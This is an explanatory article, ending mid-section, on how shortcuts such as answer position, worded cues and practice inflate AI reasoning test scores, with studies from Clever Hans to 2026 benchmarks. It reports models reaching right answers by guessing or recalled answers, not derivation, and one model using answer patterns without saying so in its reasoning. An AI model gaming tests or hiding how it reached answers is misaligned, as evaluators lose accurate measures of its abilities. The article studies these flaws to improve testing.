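# Controlling for positional and experiential shortcuts in tests of AI reasoning

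## What is a shortcut, and why can a right answer mislead?

To find out whether an AI system can reason, researchers usually give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. The count is evidence of reasoning only if the system used reasoning to reach the answers, and it can often get them right without reasoning. The right option may sit in a predictable place, the wording may give it away, or the system's training may have included practice on similar questions. A shortcut is a way of getting right answers on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists found shortcuts in animals, most famously in a horse, long before anyone built a language model.

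### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten showed his horse, Hans, to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day. Hans answered questions by tapping a front hoof. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He spelled German words using a numbered table of letters, and he seemed to know the calendar. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Von Osten charged no fee, and a commission that included a circus manager looked for trick signals and found none.

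*Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst's book on the case, describes the experiments that explained the horse's behaviour. Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series, Hans saw number cards that nobody else could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that nobody knew the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones, in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse. Then he fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square and varied whether the horse could see the questioner, who stood within earshot throughout.

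| Test | Condition | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number cards | Questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
| Number cards | Questioner did not know it | 49 | 8% |
| Sums | Questioners knew the total | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Sums | Nobody knew the total | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| Large blinders | Horse saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Large blinders | Horse did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

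Varying whether the questioner knew the answer was enough to rule out arithmetic before anyone knew what the signal was, because a person who does not know the answer cannot leak it by voice, posture or smell. The blinders then narrowed the search to vision, but they had to be big. With a smaller pair, the observers could not tell on 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signal.

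After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they unintentionally gave a small upward jerk of the head, and he took this as the sign to stop. Pfungst could then control the answer. When he asked for three plus four but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) use the story to warn AI researchers against crediting a system with a capacity it lacks. They worry just as much about tests that hide a capacity the system has.

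### Items, trials and genuine inference

An item is one question or problem in a test, such as "three plus four". A trial is one attempt by the system to answer an item. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs several trials of each item because a model's output varies from run to run. The procedure is everything about a test except the content of its items: instructions, format, order, feedback, tools and way of answering. For Hans, the procedure included who questioned him and where that person stood. The chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and close to zero for Hans, who could tap any number.

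A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. At the noon exhibitions, the questioner's head movement matched the correct sum, so watching the horse could not show which one it was responding to. To find out, Pfungst had to arrange trials in which the two did not match.

Here, a system makes a genuine inference when its answer depends on the relations stated in the item and changes when they change. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) gives a well-known pair of items that fits this definition. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" is replaced with "large", "it" refers to the trophy. A system that answers "suitcase" both times has missed the relation, even though it scores one out of two. The definition does not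 address whether the system understands anything or works the way a person does. However, the changes must be new to the system, because a system that had memorised both sentences would also get the pair right.

### Seventy per cent without reasoning

Suppose a researcher hides a prize in one of two boxes, gives an AI system clues to its location and asks which box holds the prize. Over 40 trials, the prize happens to be in the left box 28 times. A system that ignores the clues and always says "left" scores 70%.

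The usual statistical check is to ask how often guessing would do as well. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, the probability of 28 or more right answers would be

P(X ≥ 28) = [C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008,

where C(40,k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 40. (A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme low scores, gives 0.017.) By the common convention that anything below 0.05 is significant, the system has beaten chance, and it has done no reasoning whatever. There is no mistake in the calculation. It rejects one hypothesis, coin flipping, and reasoning is only one of many alternatives to coin flipping.

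A better baseline here is 70%, the highest score a system can get by giving the same answer every time. Splitting the trials by the prize's location helps even more, because it can distinguish between systems with the same total score and p value. A system that always says "left" gets 28 out of 28 when the prize is on the left and 0 out of 12 when it is on the right. A system that follows the clues imperfectly, with the same 70% success rate wherever the prize is, would get about 20 of the 28 and 8 of the 12.

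*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper's main concern is construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. Better statistics would not provide construct validity, as the boxes show.

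### Position, wording and practice

Always saying "left" is a positional shortcut: it uses where an answer or a fact stands and ignores what it says.

Other shortcuts rely on surface cues, which are features of an item's wording, length or structure that correlate with the right answer but don't justify it. Ivanova points out that in "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", associating "racecar" with "fast" is enough to settle what "it" refers to. *Chimera* (2025) reports that when the picture was withheld from models built to answer questions about pictures, open-source models could still exploit the wording of the question and options. The paper names this effect after Hans, estimates it at about 15%, and finds larger models somewhat less prone to it.

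An experiential shortcut comes from practice on the same or similar tests rather than from reasoning about the current one. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) deliberately created one by training a small language model on mathematics problems whose right answers matched their index numbers.

A shortcut can be both positional and experiential, as when a system has learned from earlier rounds that the prize is usually on the left. The distinction is still useful because a researcher can remove a bias in the present test by rearranging its items, but can do much less about what the system has already learned.

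### Why more items of the same kind do not help

Running a longer test, a natural response to doubts about a score, can greatly strengthen the evidence against coin flipping without strengthening the evidence for reasoning. In the box example, another 40 trials with the same proportions would bring the total to 56 out of 80 and lower the p value from 0.008 to about 0.0002, but they would not help show that the AI had reasoned its way to the answers.

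In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed the same thing with a neural network, a program that learns its rule from examples. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and nothing in the training pictures showed which of these rules was intended.

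Suppose two rules, one that reasons and one that uses a shortcut, give the same response to every item a test can contain. Any set of responses is then equally probable under both rules, so the responses are no evidence for one rule over the other, however many items the test has. Adding items makes the score more precise, but both rules would still earn the same score. Von Osten could not have exposed Hans's shortcut by holding more noon exhibitions, but a few dozen trials of a different sort did expose it.

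The tester needs conflict items, in which the shortcut and the correct inference lead to different answers. Examples are a star at the top left or a prize in the right-hand box. The 12 right-hand trials in the box example are conflict items that arose by chance. If the prize had been on the left all 40 times, a perfect reasoner and a system that always answered "left" would both have scored 100%.

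Researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until it emerged that they were smelling the paint. The story rests on a personal communication to one of the team, so it is more an illustration than a finding. For such cases, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology that we should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain its performance. This seems a sensible burden of proof, but it does not show that a system which could have used a shortcut did use one.

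### How researchers test a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers adjust a vast number of internal values until the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, narrower training, for instance on instructions paired with good responses, or on problems where a right answer earns a reward. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements now come increasingly from such refinement after the main training. Test items, or close variants of them, can appear in the training data at either stage.

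Testing a model normally does not change its internal values. The researcher writes a prompt, the text to which the model responds, containing instructions and an item. The prompt may also include a few worked examples, which are similar items with their answers filled in. These examples can change a result completely. Ivanova reports that two models failed on a type of grammatical question, while another model outperformed people on it once its prompt contained example sentences.

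The model then picks from a list of options or writes its own answer. Bean and colleagues found multiple choice in 40.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed and free response in 46.4%, with some using both. Multiple choice is easy to grade, but it raises the score a model can get by guessing and gives every right answer a position in the list.

Researchers can also ask the model to write out its reasoning, sometimes just by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have become more common, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the same report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A grader could check written-out reasoning for shortcuts, but graders mostly look at the final answer.

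In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models. They had a panel of models judge whether each solution had replaced the step under test with guessing, numerical search or checking a remembered answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, the panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference). Across all solutions, right and wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% on textbook problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

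The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions, missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. For a model that seldom takes shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses, which would make its figure too high. Ren and colleagues work at Alibaba, which developed one of the eleven models.

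One of Ren and colleagues' examples is also debatable. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model estimated the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypassed the number theory the problem called for. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding six consecutive primes with the right product proves the answer, and many mathematicians would accept the search as a solution. Whether it is a shortcut depends on which ability the problem is meant to measure.

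Their follow-up experiment depends less on single verdicts of that kind. They told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest wording, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the panel did not count as derived. But in physics, where shortcuts had barely raised the models' scores, one version of the instruction cut the share of properly derived answers from 26.7% to 20.9%.

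## How can the position of an answer or a fact decide the score?

Ren and colleagues needed a panel of models to check written solutions for shortcuts one by one, and the panel was often wrong. Shortcuts that rely on position are easier to catch, because a researcher can move the right answer from A to C without changing its wording, run the test again and compare the scores.

If the score changes, one possible cause is position bias, the system's tendency to pick some positions more often than others regardless of what is there. The test may also put right answers in some positions more often than in others, so that position gives information about the answer. Either can exist without the other, and their effect on a score depends on how they combine.

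### A preference in the system, a pattern in the test

Suppose a system works out the answer to a share k of the items wherever the answer stands. On the rest, it picks place j with probability bⱼ. If the right answer stands in place j on a share rⱼ of the items, the expected score with four options is

score = k + (1 − k)(r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + r₃b₃ + r₄b₄).

The b values describe the system's preference and the r values describe the test's pattern. The table gives the scores of two systems for k = 60%. When they don't know the answer, one guesses evenly among the four places and the other always chooses A.

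| Place of the right answer | Guesses evenly | Falls back on A |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 100% |
| Equally often A, B, C and D | 70% | 70% |
| Never A | 70% | 60% |

On a balanced test, the expression in brackets equals 1/4 whatever the preference is, so even a total preference for A does not change the overall score. On an unbalanced test, the same preference can raise the score by 30 points or lower it by 10.

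A system may also learn the pattern from worked examples in the prompt or from feedback on earlier trials, and shift its guesses towards the positions where answers usually appear. A lopsided test then raises its score. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a preference can be strong enough to override an answer the system would otherwise have got right, which lowers the score on a balanced test too.

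### Moving the right answer

To measure position bias, a researcher puts the right answer at A on every item, then at B on every item, and so on, and records the accuracy of each run. The usual summary is the gap between the best run and the worst:

Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

A system that ignores position scores the same wherever the correct answer appears, apart from noise. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions, which they called an "answer-moving attack". *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) reports that this made the models' scores fluctuate dramatically.

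Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, randomly shuffled the answer choices in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of nearly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They gave a model credit for a question only if it was right both in the original order and after a shuffle. Under this rule, ten open models lost between 6.2% (Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 80.3 to 75.3) and 27.2% (Falcon-40B-Instruct, from 54.7 to 39.8) of their original scores.

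A model without position bias would also have lost points, because a lucky guess seldom succeeds twice. A model that scores 80.3% by knowing some answers and guessing evenly on the rest must know about 73.7%. It would guess right both times on one in sixteen of the others, for a total of 75.4%, almost exactly Llama's score. For Falcon, the same calculation gives a score of 43.4%, which would account for about three quarters of its loss. A model that always chose A when it didn't know the answer would produce the same figures, so the count doesn't isolate position bias. It does show how much of a score rests on correct answers that become wrong when the options are reordered, which is what Gupta and colleagues wanted to measure.

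More than 95% of the original questions listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, so shuffling disrupted that order as well as changing the answers' positions. The losses were larger in problem-solving subjects, reaching 42.9% for one model.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the answer-moving test on eight newer models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The models answered each MMLU question with the right option at A, B, C and D in turn, which made 56,168 prompts per condition. They either gave a letter at once or wrote out their reasoning first, with either no worked examples or five in the prompt. The table shows Δ in percentage points.

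| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Written reasoning, no examples | Written reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
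| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy differed by 56.9 points between the run with every answer at A and the run with every answer at B. Both runs used the same questions, so the model must have got at least 56.9% of them right with the answer in one position and wrong with it in the other. Without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points, so most of the larger gap came from the examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the right answers in such examples are unevenly distributed across the positions.

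They conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The table supports this for the step from 1.7 billion parameters to 8 billion, but after that the decline is hard to see. Averaged over the four conditions, Qwen3-32B has the smallest gap (3.8 points), while the much larger Qwen3-235B has a gap of 6.6. Written reasoning has a more consistent effect, at least within the Qwen family, where it shrank every model's gap. It did not help GPT-5.2, and with five examples the gap grew.

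Li and colleagues then repeated the condition with written reasoning and no examples in four other languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
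| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, because Δ is the gap between the best and worst of four runs, and chance alone pushes it above zero. The runs in other languages used 1,425 questions each. At 80% accuracy, four independent runs of that size would differ by about two points from best to worst by chance. Chance cannot account for GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5 in Arabic. Both models look steady in English, and GPT-5.2 also looks fairly steady in Arabic and Japanese, so a model that passes the check in one language still needs checking in others.

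### Scoring 95% on random words

Nowak and colleagues studied the influence of worked examples using NonsenseQA, a benchmark on which knowledge can't help. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of 5 to 20 random words, and the four options are also random words. One option, picked at random, counts as correct, so guessing scores 25% on average.

The prompt contained five worked examples of the same kind as the test question. In each run, Nowak and colleagues put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the question. According to the conference summary of *ABCD*, a model that has just seen five answers of "A" leans toward "A" again, which in that run was always correct. Average accuracy across the runs ranged from 40.3% for Ministral-3-8B to 95.4% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the earlier answers in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B, which averaged 66.7%, appeared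 to use them without mentioning them.

If the models were following the examples, their scores should fall to about 25% when the right answers are in random positions. The text of *ABCD* reports that result for the original, unmoved arrangement, but its detailed table gives scores between 34% and 99%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, we can't rule out that the models had another clue.

To remedy this, Nowak and colleagues replace the option letters with identical dashes and ask the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small text-similarity model then finds the option closest to that answer. On NonsenseQA, this brought the averages down to between 26.8% and 54.0%, with seven of the thirteen models below 32%. Requiring the full text had a larger effect than changing the labels. On five real benchmarks, the variance of a model's accuracy across answer positions fell on average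 to about a third of its original value, though it hardly fell on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

The remedy does not remove position bias, because the options still have an order. It can also lower scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, even though Nowak and colleagues had not changed the worked examples in that test. Part of that fall could come from the unfamiliar way of answering.

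On random words, a sensible test-taker seems to have little choice but to follow the examples. Suppose the test-taker starts with no idea how often each of the four positions is correct and treats every possible split among them as equally likely. After five examples with the answer at B, the probability that the next answer is also at B is (5 + 1)/(5 + 4), or 67%. Following the pattern is sound inductive inference, but it still counts as a shortcut because a science or common-sense test is not meant to measure the ability to spot patterns in the answer key.

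The same habit can badly distort scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test about everyday situations, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with the original arrangement and 94.4% in its best run with the answer and the examples moved together. The difference reflects the prompt much more than the model's common sense.

Following the pattern becomes a mistake when the content of the question points to a different answer. The NonsenseQA runs could not test for this, since the pattern and the right answer always agreed. Li and colleagues came closer by moving the answers in the test questions while using a ready-made set of worked examples. Adding those examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 points to 10.1 but lowered GPT-5.2's from 3.6 to 2.2. Perhaps some models give the content more weight than others when it conflicts with the pattern, but a proper test would have to vary the answer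 positions in the examples too.

### Does longer reasoning remove the bias?

Li and colleagues call reasoning models "nearly immune to position bias". For multiple choice, their evidence comes from turning on thinking mode in two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across the four answer positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking, and it fell when thinking was on.

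The news site NeuronFeed summarises a study that found almost the opposite, that position bias grows as the reasoning gets longer. The study covered thirteen set-ups, including DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, smaller models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained to imitate it, and ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. In twelve of them, longer reasoning was correlated with a higher position bias score, with coefficients of 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

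Length could be a sign of difficulty, since a model may reason for longer on questions it cannot answer and then guess. To try to rule this out, the researchers cut a chain of reasoning at various points and had the model continue from there. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the share of continuations that shifted to an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at early cuts to 32% at late ones.

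This is better evidence than the correlation because it compares different moments within the same chains, but it isn't conclusive. A late restart inherits more of the original chain, including any leaning towards an answer that the model had already written down. The rise may therefore show when the model commits to an option, rather than showing that extra reasoning creates the preference.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In the formula above, the gap between the best and worst places is

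Δ = (1 − k)(largest b − smallest b).

If a model knows 90% of the answers, its accuracy can't vary by more than 10 points with the position of the correct answer, even if it always guesses the same position. Strong models therefore have little room to show a preference on MMLU. A model can look nearly unbiased on average over mostly easy questions even if it is biased on the hard ones. The large DeepSeek-R1 fits this account. According to NeuronFeed, its bias score was only 0.019 overall but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning.

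The bias should then show up when smaller models answer harder questions. Nowak and colleagues tested such models on GPQA, moving only the answers to the test questions. With ordinary letter labels, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ranged from 24.6% to 36.6% depending on the arrangement, and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B ranged from 19.0% to 29.2%. Both are reasoning models, and both were close to the chance level of 25%, so they must have guessed on most questions. Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which is about the same size but averaged 49.5%, varied by only 3.4 points. Reasoning at length does not protect a model from the bias if it can't solve the questions.

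Position can also affect choices that have no right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models reliably rejected an investment that was worse on both counts, but did comparatively badly on a check of whether they treated identical options as equally attractive. Moving an option could change how strongly a model favoured it, but it changed the choice itself only when the model was close to indifferent.

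Position can affect a model's choice much more when the options are close in value. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing one of two options equal its value minus the other's, plus 0.5 if it comes first or minus 0.5 if it comes second. If the values are equal, moving the option from second place to first raises its chance of being chosen from 38% to 62%. If the option is better by 5 units, the same move raises its chance only from 98.9% to 99.6%.

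*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had found a similar contrast when reasoning models judged answers. The models favoured whichever option came last, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, behaved similarly, so the researchers suspected that the training data caused the bias.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models, gave the reasoning models among them thinking limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens (word pieces), and found that no model's cognitive biases reliably declined as it reasoned more. The study covers cognitive bias in general, so it is only indirect evidence about answer position, but it casts doubt on the general claim that more reasoning removes bias.

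Current evidence suggests that reasoning reduces position bias mainly because the model has to guess on fewer questions. To find out whether reasoning also weakens the model's preference for certain positions, researchers would need to compare the same model's wrong answers with and without long reasoning, and count how often it picks each position.

### Facts and questions in the wrong place

The position of the information can matter as much as that of the answer. Consider the premises "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Dora". In this order, a reader can link Anna to Dora in a single pass. If the premises are scrambled, the reader has to go back and forth between them, even though the logic is the same.

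*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models of the time did best when the premises followed the steps of the solution, and that other orders could cut performance by over 30%. People also prefer premises in solution order, but the order affected the models much more. A test that always uses this order leaves part of the reasoning untested, because the system never has to work out which premise comes next.

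A model's score can also depend on where the answer lies in a long text. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. In their own test, where one of 20 documents contained the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by at most 2.7 points between the best and worst positions in all four languages. The largest gap for any model was 9.8 points. With only 500 questions per language, gaps of two or three points could be chance. Most models still did somewhat better when the relevant document came first or last.

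A model that can find one relevant fact may still fail to keep track of position in general. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *The Position Curse* that models that can find a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens fail to retrieve the last few items of a short list.

Solving a problem is also harder than finding a fact, and benchmark designers have paid less attention to where the problem appears in the text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked 11 long-text benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the content of the surrounding text and its length together. They built a test that controls all three, Context Rot Evaluation, and ran it on nine models. The test puts a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and fills the rest with other problems with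 worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose.

In prompts of about 64,000 tokens with solved problems as filler, the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% when the test problem moved from the end of the prompt to the middle. Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 94% to zero. Newer models did far better. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4, and GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 each gained 2. With only 50 problems per condition, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance.

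When the filler was unsolved problems, all four newer models still lost between 16 and 56 points of accuracy at every length. Using a thinking mode made no evident difference, which is another reason to be cautious about claims of immunity.

MiMo-v2-Flash lost no accuracy when the target problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, so position alone does not explain these failures. Its mistakes suggest that it was answering a filler problem instead of the target. In the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. For MiMo-v2-Flash, the figure was 98% when the filler was solved problems at the greatest length tested.

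In another condition, Zhang, Huang and colleagues kept the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy with the problem at the end. The models could evidently solve the problem once they had picked it out. Picking it out from many similar problems is a useful skill when a model is given long documents, but a low score on problems in the middle is little evidence of how well the model does mathematics.

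A high score on problems placed at the end of the prompt can overstate a model's ability. If every problem in a benchmark comes right before the model must answer, the model can always find it by following the rule "do the last problem", and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could find the problem elsewhere.

### Copying the last number

Position can also matter inside the model's own written reasoning. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how three small models, with one to three billion parameters, get from their written steps to a final answer. Liu took school mathematics problems that each model had solved, edited the model's written solution, and had the model state the answer from the edited version. The table shows how often that answer was right.

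| Edited solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, right final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, text cut before the final number | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No steps at all | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(Gemma's figures are lower throughout because the method interferes with the format it expects.)

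Wrong numbers in the steps had almost no effect on the score as long as the final number was right, but a wrong final number sharply lowered the score even when every step before it was correct. Qwen could sometimes finish the calculation from the steps, as it did on 39.9% of the problems when the text ended before the answer, but it seldom did so when there was a number to copy.

The shortcut depends on both a number's position and wording that announces it as the answer. When Liu added a wrong number last in the form "the answer is X", Qwen and Llama repeated it on 89% and 88% of the problems. When he introduced it with the word "Note", they repeated it on 21% and 34%. Gemma repeated new wrong numbers only 12% to 19% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were also more selective.

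Copying the last number is often correct, just as a person who has worked through a problem reads the answer off the last line. Liu found that even the models' wrong answers matched the last number in their unedited reasoning at least 90% of the time, but a model that calculated carefully and made a slip would also report the last number it wrote. The edited solutions are more informative because they separate the last number from the steps that should have produced it. They test only how the models get a final answer from the written steps, and Liu makes no claim about whether the models calculated while writing those steps.

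If a test of reasoning tampers with the written steps but leaves the final number in place, the model may give the same answer however badly the steps are damaged, whether or not it needed them to find the number originally.

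## How can the wording or structure of a question reveal its answer?

Shuffling the options changes the right answer's position but not its wording. If the right option is usually the longest, a system that always picks the longest option will score just as well after a shuffle. Surface cues like this one therefore need different tests and remedies from positional cues.

### How cues get into a test

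People who write hundreds of questions fall into habits that can reveal the answers. In language inference, a system reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the word often appears in the standard training examples of contradiction. A model can then learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", without comparing the two sentences.

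HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, suspect that this difference is why LLaMA-2-70B could pick the right ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage.

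The way the options relate to one another can also hint at the answer. RAVEN is a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last panel missing, and eight options for filling it. The program created each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one.

Suppose the right option is a large black triangle. The wrong ones might be a large black square, circle and pentagon, a small and a medium black triangle, and a grey and a white large triangle. Of the eight options, five are triangles, six are large and six are black. A system that picks the most common shape, size and colour gets the right answer without using the grid.

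I-RAVEN kept the puzzles and rebuilt the option sets. Its program starts with the right option and adds a copy with one feature changed, such as its shape. It then copies both with a second feature changed, and copies all four with a third feature changed. The eight options now cover every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Each value appears four times, so choosing the most common value of each feature doesn't identify the right option.

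### Taking the question away

The majority vote works without the grid, which suggests a general way to look for cues. A partial-input test has four steps:

1. Remove a part of each item that a solver should need, such as the question, the premise or the picture.
2. Work out the baseline, which is the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher.
3. Give what is left to a model. The tester can simply prompt an existing model, or train one on some of the cut-down items and test it on the others.
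4. Compare the score with the baseline.

In 2018, several teams trained language inference models on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis has no correct label without its premise, but these models still did better than random guessing on new items, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023).

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses using (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). This is the share of items the model answered correctly from the options alone, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

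| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Share beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (picture also removed) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Having more options makes blind guessing less successful, but the options now reveal more about which one is correct.

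Without seeing the questions, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it and 41% after training. The trained score better measures how much the answer options reveal, while the prompted score is closer to what an ordinary user of the model would see. Neither score identifies which cue in the options gives the answer away, a limitation of such scores that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of flaws in language-inference tests, points out.

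A chance-level score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a test is free of cues either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. On these items, a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

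### What lets models answer without the question?

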